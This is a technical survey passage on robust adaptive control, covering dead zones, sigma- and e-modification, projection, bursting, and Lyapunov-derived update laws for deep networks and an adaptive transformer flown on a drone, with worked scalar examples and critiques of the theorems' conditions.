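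Rohrs and colleagues had partly anticipated this. Their destabilising commands were exciting by the usual definition, so excitation helps only at frequencies where the model is accurate, and the loop may still tolerate only extremely small modelling errors. Kokotovic, Riedle and Praly (1985) made the related theoretical point that tiny neglected time constants can destroy the strictly positive real property. Later researchers have used the Rohrs plant as a benchmark. *Robust Sampled-Data Adaptive Control of the Rohrs Counterexamples*, for example, reports that a different kind of adaptive controller stabilises the plant and follows a sinusoidal command.

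The counterexample showed that hardly any physical plant satisfies the assumptions of the earlier theorems. It violated those assumptions, so it did not refute the theorems. Control theorists responded by changing the update law to keep the weights bounded without relying on the command.

### Dead zone

The most direct way to follow Åström's rule is to stop learning when the error is so small that the disturbance alone could explain it. In the scalar example the threshold is $0.3/3=0.1$. The update law becomes $\dot{\hat\theta}=\gamma xD(e)$, with

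$$D(e)=\begin{cases}e-0.1 & e>0.1\\ 0 & |e|\le0.1\\ e+0.1 & e<-0.1.\end{cases}$$

Putting $D(e)$ in place of $e$ in the Lyapunov function gives

$$V=\frac{D(e)^2}{2}+\frac{\tilde\theta^2}{2\gamma},\qquad \dot V=D(e)\,(-3e+d)\le-3D(e)^2 .$$

This is the same inequality as in the undisturbed case. $V$ never rises, so the weight error never exceeds 2.84 from the usual start. Barbalat's lemma shows that $D(e)$ goes to zero, so the tracking error ends within 0.1.

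This repair gives the tightest final bound on the error of those discussed here, but the designer must know a limit on the disturbance. If the true disturbance exceeds the assumed limit, $V$ can rise again. If the designer cautiously assumes a limit of 1.5, the controller does not respond to any error up to 0.5. It also remains unresponsive to small errors after the disturbance has disappeared.

### Sigma-modification

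Ioannou and Kokotovic (1982), in *Singular Perturbations and Robust Redesign of Adaptive Control*, added a constant leak that pulls the weights toward zero, much as weight decay does in machine learning. For the scalar example the law is

$$\dot{\hat\theta}=\gamma\,(xe-\sigma\hat\theta).$$

With $\sigma=0.1$, the derivative of the original $V$ becomes $-3e^2+ed-0.1\,\tilde\theta\hat\theta$. Two elementary inequalities separate the terms. The disturbance term $ed$ is at most $1.5e^2+0.015$, and $-\tilde\theta\hat\theta$ is at most $-\tfrac12\tilde\theta^2+\tfrac12\theta^{*2}$. Since $\theta^*=2$,

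$$\dot V\le-1.5e^2-0.05\tilde\theta^2+0.215 .$$

The weight error now appears with a minus sign, so $V$ is guaranteed to decrease everywhere outside the ellipse $1.5e^2+0.05\tilde\theta^2\le0.215$. The designer can run this law without knowing a limit on the disturbance, but needs one to calculate the bound.

The final bound on the tracking error is $|e|=0.93$, the largest error on the level set $V=0.43$. This is the smallest level set of $V$ that contains the ellipse. The ellipse itself reaches only $|e|=0.38$, but $V$ can rise inside it and the state can leave it again. Only a level set of $V$ can trap the state. The level set reaches a larger error because it must include the ends of the ellipse, where the tracking error is zero and the weight error is 2.07. All of $V$ is in the weight error there, and a change of task can turn it into tracking error. The smaller value, 0.38, is a valid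 bound on the long-run RMS error.

A weaker leak hardly improves the peak bound. Without a disturbance, the same calculation gives a final level of $V=\theta^{*2}/2\gamma=0.4$, which does not depend on $\sigma$ as long as the leak is slow. *Global Stability Notions to Enhance the Rigor and Robustness of Adaptive Control* (2024) derives a similar residual and criticises it because it depends on the unknown $\theta^*$, so the designer cannot compute it beforehand.

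With the leak, the error is also no longer guaranteed to converge to zero. If there is no disturbance and the controller has to hold $x$ at 1, the basic law brings $x$ exactly to 1. With the leak, $x$ settles at 1.14, because only a permanent error can offset the leak's pull on the weight. Ioannou and Kokotovic put this error at the order of $\sqrt\sigma$ and accepted it in exchange for bounded signals when the plant has neglected dynamics.

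Their simulations show the limits of the leak. The plant had a neglected time constant of 0.05. With a command of $3\sin10t$, the error grew without bound when the leak $\sigma$ was 0, 0.02 or 0.06, but stayed bounded at 0.08. No leak worked with a slower command and a time constant of 0.08, or with the original time constant and an initial error of 2.5 instead of 1. Their theorem accordingly covers only a limited region of starting points, which shrinks as the adaptation gain rises.

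A later variant, in *Robust Adaptive Control* (1984), switches the leak off while the size of the weights is below a chosen limit. If the size of the ideal weights is below that limit, the leak does not pull the weights away from them.

### E-modification

Narendra and Annaswamy (1987), in *A new adaptive law for robust adaptation without persistent excitation*, made the leak proportional to the size of the error:

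$$\dot{\hat\theta}=\gamma\,(xe-\sigma|e|\hat\theta).$$

Every term in $\dot V$ now contains $|e|$. In the scalar example,

$$\dot V\le|e|\left(-3|e|+0.3-0.1\,(\tilde\theta^2+2\tilde\theta)\right).$$

Since $\tilde\theta^2+2\tilde\theta$ is never below $-1$, the bracket is negative whenever $|e|$ exceeds $0.4/3\approx0.133$. It is also negative whenever $|\tilde\theta|$ exceeds 3. $V$ therefore decreases everywhere outside the rectangle $|e|\le0.133$, $|\tilde\theta|\le3$, except at instants when $e=0$ and $V$ is momentarily constant.

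The smallest level set that encloses the rectangle is $V=0.909$, and almost all of that value comes from the weight error at the corners. On this level set, the tracking error can reach 1.35, ten times the width of the rectangle. As before, the rectangle's width bounds the long-run RMS error.

E-modification's fading leak does less damage than sigma-modification on an undisturbed plant, but it keeps exact tracking only if the signals are strong enough. When the controller holds $x$ at 1, the weight converges to 2 and the error to zero. Near the solution, the correction has strength $|x_d|$ and the leak has strength $\sigma|\theta^*|=0.2$. At $x_d=0.1$ the leak is stronger, so it pulls the weight down to 1.3 and leaves a permanent error of 0.03, compared with 0.13 under sigma-modification.

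### Projection

Projection leaves the update law alone until the weights approach the edge of an allowed set. Lavretsky, Gibson and Annaswamy (2011), in *Projection Operator in Adaptive Systems*, describe the set with a smooth convex function $f$. The simplest choice is

$$f(\theta)=\frac{\|\theta\|^2-R^2}{2\varepsilon R+\varepsilon^2},$$

which is 0 at radius $R$ and 1 at radius $R+\varepsilon$. If $y$ is the update that the basic law proposes, the operator is

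$$\mathrm{Proj}(\theta,y)=\begin{cases}y-\dfrac{\nabla f\,\nabla f^\top}{\|\nabla f\|^2}\,y\,f(\theta) & \text{if } f(\theta)>0 \text{ and } y^\top\nabla f>0\\[2mm] y & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

The gradient $\nabla f$ points outward. In the band between the two radii, the operator removes a fraction $f$ of the outward part of the update. It leaves inward and sideways motion unchanged. With $R=3$ and $\varepsilon=0.5$ in the scalar example, an outward update at $\hat\theta=3.25$ keeps about half of its size, and one at 3.5 stops completely. (A matrix of adaptation gains requires a slightly different formula.)

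The weights cannot leave the outer set. While the projection is active, the law $\dot\theta=\gamma\,\mathrm{Proj}(\theta,y)$ gives

$$\dot f=\gamma\,\nabla f^\top y\,(1-f),$$

which is zero when $f=1$. This argument does not mention the plant, the disturbance or the tracking error, so the weights would stay bounded even if all of those grew without limit. The leaks offer no such guarantee, because their bounds on the weights come from the same inequality as the bound on the error.

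The projection must also not spoil the Lyapunov proof. The key inequality is

$$(\theta-\theta^*)^\top\left(\mathrm{Proj}(\theta,y)-y\right)\le0 ,$$

for any $\theta^*$ inside the inner set. It holds because the ideal weights lie inward of every point in the band, so removing outward motion can only help. The scalar example then has $\dot V\le-3e^2+ed$, as under the basic law, but with the weight error limited to 5.5. In the drift example the weight now stops at 3.5, far below the value of 29 at which the actuator lags cause instability. The enclosing level set is very loose, since it allows a tracking error of 2.46, while the long-run RMS error is at most 0.1.

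All this depends on knowing beforehand where the ideal weights are. If $\theta^*$ were 5 instead of 2, the weight would stop at 3.5, and a controller meant to hold $x$ at 1 would hold it at 2. If $\theta^*$ were 7, no weight in the allowed set could stabilise the plant, and the state would grow exponentially even though the weight stayed bounded. A designer can enlarge the set to be safe, but this loosens the bounds and makes bursting worse.

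### Bursting

A burst is a brief period of large error after a long period of small error. Bursts are the practical consequence of the gap between the RMS and peak bounds above. Anderson (1985), in *Adaptive systems, lack of persistency of excitation and bursting phenomena*, linked them to poor excitation.

In the scalar example under the basic law, suppose the controller holds $x$ at 0.1 against the disturbance of 0.3. The weight settles at 5, which is 3 too high, and the error is zero. If the command then moves to 1 within a tenth of a second, the excess weight causes an error of about $-0.4$ before the weight comes back down. A disturbance of only 0.03 would produce the same burst if $x$ had been held at 0.01, but the drift would take a hundred times as long.

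Tsakalis (1997), in *Bursting Scenaria in Adaptive Algorithms*, proved that this limitation applies to any algorithm that finds the correct weights from clean, exciting data. When the inputs are small enough, an arbitrarily small disturbance can make the measurements exactly what they would be if some wrong set of weights were the true one. The algorithm then converges to the wrong weights, as it should given those measurements. A large input in the right direction then causes a burst of error, and the cycle can repeat forever. The worst burst is proportional to the size of the allowed set of weights and does not shrink to zero with the disturbance.

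Projection therefore limits bursts but does not prevent them. Tsakalis simulated a controller with two weights whose correct values were 1 and $-1$, and allowed the second to range from $-4$ to 4. A disturbance below 0.5 drove the weights close to 1 and 4, where the loop was unstable, and large bursts followed whenever the command increased. A dead zone with a threshold of 0.6 greatly reduced the bursts, but the error during large commands then reached nearly 2. Shrinking the allowed set as data ruled out parts of it gave the best results, but this method requires a reliable limit on the disturbance at every moment.

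For a plant with constant parameters, a correctly chosen dead zone rules out endless bursts. This guarantee fails if the true weights change, even slowly, because they can change during a quiet period without affecting any measurement, and no update law can track such a change.

Hsu and Costa (1987), in *Bursting phenomena in continuous-time adaptive systems with a σ-modification*, showed that leaks can also cause bursts. With no disturbance, a weak leak of $\sigma=0.001$ and a weaker fixed gain of $k=1$, the scalar plant's loop is unstable unless $\hat\theta$ exceeds 1. If the loop has to hold $x$ at zero, starting from the correct weight and an error of 0.01, the error shrinks until it no longer counteracts the leak, which takes the weight below 1 in a little over two minutes. The error then grows from a tiny value and suddenly reaches about 0.27 after about five minutes. This pushes the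 weight back up, and the cycle repeats with smaller bursts until the error settles at 0.03. Kuznetsov and Piccardi (1994), in *Bifurcations and chaos in a periodically forced prototype adaptive control system*, found that a first-order plant with sigma-modification can become chaotic under a periodic input, although its trajectories remain bounded, as the theory predicts.

Bursts can also continue forever under a constant command. Åström, in *Bursting Phenomena in Adaptive Control*, gives a discrete-time example in which the plant has an unmodelled constant input $a$ and must hold its output at $y_0$. The weight drifts to an equilibrium where the output is correct but the weight is off by $a/y_0$. With $y_0=1$ and his settings, this equilibrium is stable at $a=0.9$ but loses its stability at about $a=0.95$. Beyond that, the output starts to oscillate around $y_0$. The large oscillation carries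 enough information to pull the weight back toward its true value, after which the output settles and the drift begins again.

### Neglected dynamics and projection

All the inequalities so far assume a disturbance with a fixed limit. Neglected dynamics are harder to handle because the error they cause grows with the command, which grows with the weights. In *Trustable Autonomous Systems Using Adaptive Control* (2011), Matsutani, Annaswamy and colleagues showed that projection can restore a guarantee for linear plants whose full state the controller can measure. They model the neglected dynamics as a stable system that takes the command as input and adds its output to the command. Projection first bounds the weights, regardless of the error. The rest of the loop then behaves like a linear system with bounded, time-varying coefficients, and they use an extended Lyapunov function to prove that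 all signals stay bounded from any initial state of the plant. They say the other modifications could not have given this result because the weight bounds from those modifications depend on the error.

The condition is that the neglected dynamics be weak enough:

$$4\,\beta_m\beta_\eta\,\theta_{\max}\lambda_{\max}<1 .$$

Here $\theta_{\max}$ is the largest feedback weight that the projection allows, and $\lambda_{\max}$ is the largest possible gain of the plant. $\beta_m$ is small if the reference model is fast, and $\beta_\eta$ is small if the neglected part is fast and weak. In the scalar example, the fixed and learned feedback together can reach 6.5. If the neglected part is a single first-order mode, the condition allows it to add as much as 46% of a steady command. A larger set of allowed weights would lower this limit, so a designer who knows less about the plant has to accept a smaller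 robustness margin.

The result requires measuring the full state, which many controllers cannot do, and the designer must know the bound on the weights. The paper also lets the ideal weights lie anywhere in the outer set, but the key inequality requires them to lie in the inner one. For example, with the radii used above, if the ideal weight is 3.4 and the current weight is 3.2, the projection would slow the weight's move toward its ideal value. The paper's formulas for $\beta_m$ and $\beta_\eta$ are exact for single numbers and symmetric matrices but can be too optimistic for other matrices.

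The extension to time delays is much weaker. Matsutani and colleagues replace the delay with a rational approximation and apply the same theorem, but they acknowledge that the condition essentially requires the uncertain plant to be stable without control. With the simplest approximation, the scalar example allows a feedback weight of at most 0.75 but needs 5 to match its reference model.

The table compares the four repairs. The error bounds are for the scalar example with a disturbance of at most 0.3, and the two leaks use $\sigma=0.1$.

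| Repair | What the designer must know | Peak error allowed by the proof | Long-run RMS error | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dead zone | A limit on the disturbance | 0.1 eventually | 0.1 | Ignores small errors permanently; no protection if the true weights change |
| Sigma-modification | Nothing to run it; limits on $d$ and $\theta^*$ to compute the bound | 0.93 eventually | 0.38 | Permanent error even without a disturbance; can cause bursts |
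| E-modification | The same | 1.35 | 0.13 | Exact tracking only with strong enough signals |
| Projection | A set that contains the ideal weights | 2.46 | 0.10 | Bursts in proportion to the set; can fail completely if the set is wrong |

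## Extending the proof to deep networks

In every update law so far, the unknown weight error multiplies a signal that the controller can measure, so the designer can choose an update that cancels the product. A network with several layers of adjustable weights lacks this structure.

The smallest example replaces the scalar controller's single weight $\hat\theta$ with a product of two weights, $\hat w\hat v$, as if $x$ passed through one layer and then another. The plant is still $\dot x=\theta^*x+u$ with $\theta^*=2$, so any pair with $w^*v^*=2$ is ideal. With the weight errors $\tilde w=\hat w-w^*$ and $\tilde v=\hat v-v^*$, the error equation is

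$$\dot e=-ke-(\hat v\tilde w+\hat w\tilde v)\,x+\tilde w\tilde v\,x .$$

Each term in the bracket is an unknown error times a known weight. The laws $\dot{\hat w}=\gamma\hat vxe$ and $\dot{\hat v}=\gamma\hat wxe$ cancel both of them in $\dot V$. The last term is a product of two unknowns, and no update law can cancel it. What remains is

$$\dot V=-ke^2+\tilde w\tilde v\,xe ,$$

which can be positive.

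This failure can keep the controller from reaching its target. If both weights start at zero and the task is to hold $x$ at 1 with $k=3$, neither weight ever changes, because each weight's update is proportional to the other weight, and $x$ settles at 3. The one-weight controller, also starting from zero, brings $x$ to 1. A deep network has the same difficulty at every layer, with nonlinear functions between the layers.

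### From fixed features to trained layers

The early neural controllers with stability proofs kept the output linear in the adapted weights, so the classical proof still applied. Sanner and Slotine, in *Gaussian Networks for Direct Adaptive Control* (1992), used one layer of bell-shaped functions at fixed positions and adapted only the weights that add them up. The drawback is that the number of functions grows exponentially with the number of state variables. A grid with ten functions along each axis has a hundred functions for a plant with two state variables and a million for one with six.

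In 1996 Lewis, Yesildirek and Liu published a robot controller that also adapted the weights feeding into a single hidden layer. They expanded the network's output in a Taylor series around the current weights, which separates the part an update law can cancel from a remainder it cannot.

Between 2019 and 2021 several groups built controllers around deeper networks, but their update laws adapted only the output layer in real time. A separate process collected data, retrained the inner layers by ordinary gradient descent and periodically installed the new weights. Le, Greene and colleagues (2021), in *Real-Time Modular Deep Neural Network-Based Adaptive Control of Nonlinear Systems*, pointed out that this leaves the designer to decide when to collect data and swap the weights. They let the inner layers learn continuously, but derived only a limit on how fast those layers' weights may change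 and left the choice of update law to the designer.

### An update law for every layer

Later the same year, Patil, Le and colleagues (2021), in *Lyapunov-Derived Control and Adaptive Update Laws for Inner and Outer Layer Weights*, gave the first law that follows from a Lyapunov proof for every layer. Their plant is $\dot x=f(x)+u$, where $f$ is unknown. The network has weight matrices $\hat V_0,\dots,\hat V_k$, with a vector of activation functions $\phi_j$ before each matrix after the first:

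$$\hat\Phi=\hat V_k^\top\phi_k\!\left(\hat V_{k-1}^\top\phi_{k-1}\left(\cdots\hat V_0^\top x_d\right)\right).$$

Its input is the desired state $x_d$ (with an extra 1 for bias weights) and not the actual state $x$. The command is

$$u=\dot x_d-\rho(\|e\|)\,e-k_1e-k_s\,\mathrm{sgn}(e)-\hat\Phi .$$

The term with $\rho$ compensates for evaluating the network at $x_d$ instead of $x$. It has to outweigh the difference between $f(x)$ and $f(x_d)$, so the designer must know how fast $f$ can change. The term with $k_s$ is a robust term, a fixed feedback that can cancel any disturbance up to a certain size. Because $\mathrm{sgn}(e)$ is $+1$ or $-1$ for each component of the error, this term pushes the error toward zero at full strength, however small the error is.

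Let $\Phi^*$ be the output with the ideal weights, and $\bar\varepsilon$ a limit on the approximation error $\varepsilon$. The error equation is then

$$\dot e=\left[f(x)-f(x_d)-\rho e\right]-k_1e-k_s\,\mathrm{sgn}(e)+\varepsilon+\left(\Phi^*-\hat\Phi\right).$$

Patil and colleagues expand the last bracket one layer at a time. With the weights of each layer stacked into a vector, the result is

$$\Phi^*-\hat\Phi=-\sum_{j=0}^{k}\Lambda_j\tilde V_j+\Delta .$$

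$\Lambda_j$ is the derivative of the network's output with respect to the weights of layer $j$, which the controller can compute. $\Delta$ is the Taylor remainder, which contains all terms of second and higher order in the weight errors. In the two-weight example, $\Delta$ is $\tilde w\tilde v$ times the input.

The update law cancels the sum:

$$\dot{\hat V}_j=\mathrm{Proj}\left(\Gamma_j\Lambda_j^\top e\right),$$

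where $\Gamma_j$ is the adaptation gain of layer $j$. The controller can compute $\Lambda_j^\top e$ by passing a signal backward through the network. It starts with $\delta_k=e$ at the output and applies

$$\delta_{j-1}=\hat\phi_j'^{\top}\hat V_j\,\delta_j$$

until it reaches the first layer. Before projection, and with a scalar gain $\gamma_j$, the update of layer $j$ is $\gamma_j\hat\phi_j\delta_j^\top$, the layer's input times the signal that arrives from above.

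This is backpropagation, the procedure that computes gradients in ordinary network training, with one change. In ordinary training, the backward signal starts as the gap between the correct output and the network's output. The controller cannot measure that gap without knowing $f$, so it starts from the tracking error $e$ instead. If the robust term is absent and the gap changes slowly, $e$ is roughly the gap divided by $k_1$. The law then behaves like gradient descent on the squared gap, with a smaller step and a short delay.

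The Lyapunov function is the usual one, with the weight errors of all layers included. The first-order terms cancel, and the projection inequality ensures that the projection does no harm. The result is

$$\dot V\le-k_1\|e\|^2-\left(k_s-\bar\varepsilon-c\right)\|e\| ,$$

where $c$ is a bound on the remainder $\Delta$. Such a bound exists because projection keeps the weights in a finite set and the designer chooses a bounded $x_d$. If

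$$k_s>\bar\varepsilon+c ,$$

the tracking error goes to zero from any initial state of the plant. As before, the weights stay bounded but need not approach the ideal ones. The proof also covers activation functions with a kink, such as the leaky ReLU, which passes positive inputs unchanged and multiplies negative ones by a small number.

### What the derived law adds to the robust term

Once projection has confined the weights, the network's entire error $\Phi^*-\hat\Phi$ has some finite bound $B$, whatever rule moves the weights. The error equation then gives

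$$\frac{d}{dt}\|e\|\le-k_1\|e\|-\left(k_s-\bar\varepsilon-B\right).$$

If $k_s$ exceeds $\bar\varepsilon+B$, the error reaches exactly zero in finite time, even if the weights are frozen or moving at random. For example, suppose the two-weight controller has its input fixed at $x_d=1$, both weights frozen at zero, $\rho=2$, $k_1=3$ and $k_s=2.5$. Starting from $e=1$, the error reaches zero after 0.65 seconds, although the network contributes nothing.

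The derived law therefore improves the guarantee only if the remainder bound $c$ is smaller than the bound the designer would need without that law. Suppose the designer knows only that each ideal weight lies between $-2$ and 2, and confines the current weights to the same range.

| Controller | Robust gain $k_s$ that guarantees convergence |
|---|---|
| No network | Above 4 |
| Two weights moved by any rule within the limits | Above 8 |
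| Two weights moved by the derived law, using the theorem | Above 16 |

The theorem gives the worst figure of the three. Its worst case occurs when the ideal weights are 2 and 2 and the current weights are $-2$ and $-2$. Both pairs multiply to 4, so the network's output is correct, but the remainder is 16 and the first-order part is $-16$.

Larger networks have the same problem. Suppose a network has no bias weights after the first layer, and its activation functions are zero at zero, like tanh and the leaky ReLU. If all the current weights are zero, the output and all its derivatives are zero, so the remainder equals the whole ideal output. A bound $c$ that covers every allowed set of weights must cover this case. Any robust gain that satisfies the theorem's condition is therefore also large enough to make the error converge without the network.

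A strong robust term also hampers learning. Every update is proportional to $e$, so once the robust term has forced $e$ to zero, the weights stop changing, whatever their values. It strains the actuators too, because the command has to switch sign infinitely fast to hold the error at zero. A digital controller running at 50 steps per second with $k_s=16$ can move the error by about 0.3 in one step, so the command chatters.

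The modular design of Le and colleagues also supports this point. In their theorem, any inner-layer law within the growth limit gives convergence if the robust gain is large enough. They simulated two laws on a six-layer network, one loosely based on an existing training method and the other an arbitrary mixture of exponentials and tanh functions of the error. Tracking improved under both as the layers learned in turn. With the first law, the RMS error fell from 0.735 while the first layer was learning to 0.289 by the end. The second law did somewhat worse. The theorem does not cover these runs, because with the simulation's weight limits and learning gains it requires a robust gain above three million, and the gain used was 0.5.

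The derived law has a theoretical advantage when the weights start close to ideal. If the ideal weights are 2 and 1 and the current ones are 2.1 and 1.1, the product is off by 0.31 but the remainder is only 0.01. The remainder shrinks with the square of the weight error, and as long as $V$ does not rise, the weights cannot move far. If a designer could guarantee such a start, perhaps through pre-training, they could prove convergence with a far smaller robust gain than a controller with arbitrary learning would need. The theorem for all initial weights does not reflect this advantage.

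Another option is to drop the robust term and give up exact convergence. In a later paper, *Lyapunov-Based Deep Residual Neural Network (ResNet) Adaptive Control*, Patil, Le and colleagues (2025) describe the robust term as a convenience, not a key part of the method. They note that sigma-modification or e-modification can replace it, but the error is then only guaranteed to be ultimately bounded. In one simulation with e-modification, the error eventually stayed within 0.15.

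They add that the designer then does not have to know the limits on the weights, the remainder or the approximation error. The law can run without these limits, but the proof still needs the leak to outweigh the remainder. In the two-weight example, the remainder is at most $\tfrac12|x_d|$ times the squared weight error, so the standard argument for e-modification works only if $\sigma$ exceeds $\tfrac12|x_d|$. In a deep network, the corresponding threshold depends on how sharply the output curves as the weights change, and this curvature usually grows with the weights.

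Researchers outside the Florida group have found that stability can be fragile in practice. *Nonparametric adaptive control and prediction* (2021) compared an update law for a multilayer network with one that adapts only the output weights of fixed random features. The multilayer network performed better, but many learning rates made the system unstable, and the stable range depended on the architecture, whereas the random-feature law is provably stable at any learning rate.

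### What the first simulations compared

Patil and colleagues tested their 2021 law on a simulated plant with two state variables and a smooth periodic task lasting ten seconds. Their larger networks had ten layers of 30 neurons each. They compared adapting all layers with two alternatives, adapting only the output layer and using a network they had trained on 600 seconds of simulated data and then frozen.

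The comparison omitted the robust term to isolate the network's effect. This was a sensible choice, but it means that the theorem does not cover any of the compared runs. Over the last five seconds, adapting all layers gave an error in estimating $f$ about a tenth of the pre-trained network's and half that of output-layer adaptation. The tracking error was also lower over those five seconds, but over the full ten seconds it was higher than with either alternative, because adapting every layer caused a large initial overshoot. An engineer whose plant must never leave a safe range might reasonably prefer one of the alternatives, despite its worse final accuracy.

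In separate runs with the robust term, the tracking error converged within half a second. These runs are good evidence that the controller can work, but they did not meet the theorem's condition either. The robust gain was 1, and the projection allowed each layer's weights a norm of up to 5,000. With that limit, even a tanh network can output 5,000, so the remainder bound $c$ has to be at least that large.

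### Other architectures

The same method works for many other networks. The designer expands the network's output, cancels the first-order part and bounds the remainder. Residual networks add shortcuts that carry a layer's input past it. In a simulation with ten state variables, Patil and colleagues found that the shortcuts reduced the tracking error by 64% compared with a plain network of 20 hidden layers. The derivatives in the plain network had almost vanished, so its weights barely changed. The 64% figure compares the best of 10,000 random initialisations of each network, so it is weak evidence about a typical initialisation. Both runs used a robust gain of 2, and the plain network still tracked poorly, which suggests that this gain was too small to meet the theorem's condition.

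*Lyapunov-Based Graph Neural Networks for Adaptive Control of Multi-Agent Systems* (Fallin, Nino and colleagues, 2025) derives learning rules for networks whose layers exchange messages between neighbouring agents. In simulations of six agents following a target, the position error was 20.8% lower than with a plain deep network, and 48.1% lower when each agent could also learn which neighbours to prioritise. *Lyapunov-Based Dropout Deep Neural Network (Lb-DDNN) Controller* (Akbari, Griffis and colleagues, 2023) randomly switches off some weights during learning and reports a 38% lower tracking error in simulation. *Accelerated Gradient Approach For Deep Neural Network-Based Adaptive Control* (Le, Patil and colleagues, 2024) adds momentum to the update, and *LyLA-Therm* (2025) adds random exploration.

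*Simultaneous Online System Identification and Control* (2023) lists laws for LSTMs (networks with an internal memory) among the extensions. It notes that none of these earlier results guarantees that the network learns the plant's dynamics. The lack of this guarantee is one reason for developing laws that also learn from stored data.

### An adaptive transformer

The transformer, the architecture behind most large language models, processes a sequence by computing how much each element should draw on the others, an operation called attention. In *Lyapunov-based Adaptive Transformer (LyAT) for Control of Stochastic Nonlinear Systems* (2025), Akbari, Shen and colleagues derived an update law for all the weights of a small transformer and tested it in flight on a drone.

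Their transformer receives the last 20 values of the state, the desired state and the tracking error, along with its own last 20 outputs. It estimates the unknown part of the plant's motion, including a correction for random disturbances. The command is $\dot x_d-k_ee-\hat\Phi$, converted into inputs the plant accepts, and it has no robust term. The update law combines the deep-network law with sigma-modification and projection:

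$$\dot{\hat\theta}=\mathrm{Proj}\left(\Gamma\Phi'^{\top}e-\Gamma\sigma\hat\theta\right).$$

$\Phi'$ is the derivative of the output with respect to all the weights. The projection keeps the norm of the weights below a chosen limit $\bar\theta$.

Because the disturbances are random and have no fixed limit, the proof cannot guarantee that the error always stays within a bound. Akbari and colleagues prove instead that the combined size of the tracking error and the weight error remains below a radius $r$ with at least a certain probability. This extends earlier work on plain networks by Akbari, Nino and colleagues (2024), in *Lyapunov-Based Deep Neural Networks for Adaptive Control of Stochastic Nonlinear Systems*. Even after the initial transient has died out, the failure probability that the theorem allows is at least $(r_0/r)^2$, where

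$$r_0^2=\frac{\alpha_2}{\alpha_1}\cdot\frac{b_1}{b_2},\qquad b_1=\frac{\bar\varepsilon^2}{2k_e}+\frac{\sigma\bar\theta^2}{2}+\text{a noise term}.$$

The ratio $\alpha_2/\alpha_1$ depends on the adaptation gain, and $b_2$ is the guaranteed rate of convergence, which has to be below $\sigma/2$. It follows that $b_1/b_2$ is always greater than $\bar\theta^2$, so

$$r_0>\bar\theta\sqrt{\alpha_2/\alpha_1}.$$

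Doubling the allowed size of the weights doubles this lower limit. Weakening the leak does not reduce it, because $\sigma$ cancels, as it did in the peak bound for sigma-modification. A weaker leak makes the full bound larger, since the approximation error and the noise are divided by a smaller $b_2$.

The drone was a Freefly Astro, a quadcopter about 1.4 metres across including its propellers. It followed a figure eight, 15 metres long and 6 metres wide, outdoors for 240 seconds. The transformer sent velocity commands to a standard autopilot about 20 times per second and had about 40,000 weights, by the paper's formula. After about ten seconds of settling, the error was mostly between 0.1 and 0.3 metres. The RMS error over the whole flight was 0.2175 metres.

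Akbari and colleagues did not fly a baseline, so the flight does not show how much the transformer contributed. The autopilot already stabilised the drone, and the command included the desired velocity and ordinary feedback with $k_e=0.8$. For slowly changing errors, the same controller without the transformer would have an RMS error of about 0.22 metres if the drone's velocity were off by about 0.17 metres per second, roughly an eighth of the top speed along the path. A second flight with the network switched off could easily have settled the question.

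The theorem's bound is almost uninformative for this flight. The settings were $\bar\theta=10$, $\Gamma=0.02$ and $\sigma=10^{-6}$. With the paper's constants, $\alpha_2/\alpha_1$ is 100 and $r_0$ is above 100. For a guarantee with 90% probability, the radius has to be at least 316, in units that mix metres, metres per second and weights, whereas projection alone keeps the weight error below 20. An approximation error $\bar\varepsilon$ of only 0.1 would by itself raise $r_0$ above 1,100.

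The flight also does not meet the theorem's conditions. One requires the Taylor remainder to be small compared with the leak. With these settings, that limits the remainder to $5\times10^{-9}$ times the squared weight error, so the transformer would have to be almost exactly linear in its weights. Another requires at least as many independent inputs as state variables, but the experiment lists six state variables and three velocity commands. The bounded error is evidence that the update law can run on real hardware without destabilising a drone that an autopilot is already flying. It is weaker evidence for the guarantee, which Akbari and colleagues say it validates.

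### Who can check the assumptions

The theorem for the 2021 law requires a known limit on the ideal weights, which nobody can measure. This assumption is based on the universal approximation theorem, which shows that a large enough network can match any continuous function on a bounded region to any desired accuracy. The theorem does not give the size of the network or its weights needed for an unknown function.

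The designer can make the assumption true by defining the ideal weights as the best ones within the allowed set. The uncertainty then moves to the approximation error $\bar\varepsilon$. If the set is too small, $\bar\varepsilon$ is large, and a robust term meant to cover it may be too weak. Estimating $\bar\varepsilon$ requires samples of the true dynamics from a simulator or recorded runs, so the estimate's accuracy is limited by the accuracy of the simulator or the coverage of the recordings.

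The ideal weights are not unique. Swapping two neurons in a layer, together with their connections, leaves the output unchanged, and so does reversing the signs of all the weights into and out of a tanh neuron. A single layer of seven tanh neurons therefore has 645,120 equivalent versions of the same weights. The proof works with any of them, so a designer may as well pick the one nearest to the starting weights. Leaky ReLU networks have continuous families of equivalent weights, because doubling the weights into a neuron and halving those out of it leaves the output unchanged. *Adaptive Control as an Information Gradient Flow* explains that even abundant data cannot single out one set of weights from such a family. A leak in the learning rule can, but it reduces accuracy.

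The designer also has to know the region of states where the approximation holds. The 2021 law meets this requirement because its network's only input is the desired state, which the designer chooses. But the law then needs the $\rho$ term. In the scalar example, knowing $\rho$ amounts to knowing a limit on $|\theta^*|$, and a fixed feedback gain based on that limit could stabilise the plant without learning.

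The residual network and the transformer take the actual state as input, so their proofs have to show that the state never leaves the region where the approximation holds. Without noise, $V$ cannot rise while the state is inside this region, so if $V$ starts low enough, the state never reaches the boundary. But the starting value of $V$ includes the initial weight error. With an adaptation gain of 1, the Lyapunov bound allows all of that error to turn into tracking error. If the ideal weights have a norm of 50 and the network starts near zero, the approximation has to hold for states up to about 50 units from the desired path. A larger region generally needs a larger network or larger weights, which enlarge the region that the proof requires. The designer has to find a region, a network and a gain that together meet these requirements, without knowing $f$.

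A running controller can at least record whether the state leaves the region where the designer tested the approximation, and whether the weights reach their limits. Weights at a limit may mean the allowed set is too small. In the first simulation of Le and colleagues, the weights of two layers quickly reached their limits. The tracking error still fell during the run, so an engineer who watched only the error would not have noticed the problem with the weights.

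## What gradient descent guarantees and how practice keeps it stable

The loss is the natural measure of total error in ordinary network training, which has no plant and no tracking error. If the steps are small enough, the loss is a Lyapunov function of gradient descent.

### The descent lemma

Write $f(\theta)$ for the loss and $\eta$ for the learning rate, so that each step is $\theta_{k+1}=\theta_k-\eta\nabla f(\theta_k)$. Suppose that $f$ is $L$-smooth, which means that its slope changes by at most $L$ times the distance moved. The lecture notes *Introduction to stochastic gradient methods* (2026) derive the descent lemma, which for a gradient step gives

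$$f(\theta_{k+1})\le f(\theta_k)-\eta\left(1-\frac{L\eta}{2}\right)\|\nabla f(\theta_k)\|^2 .$$

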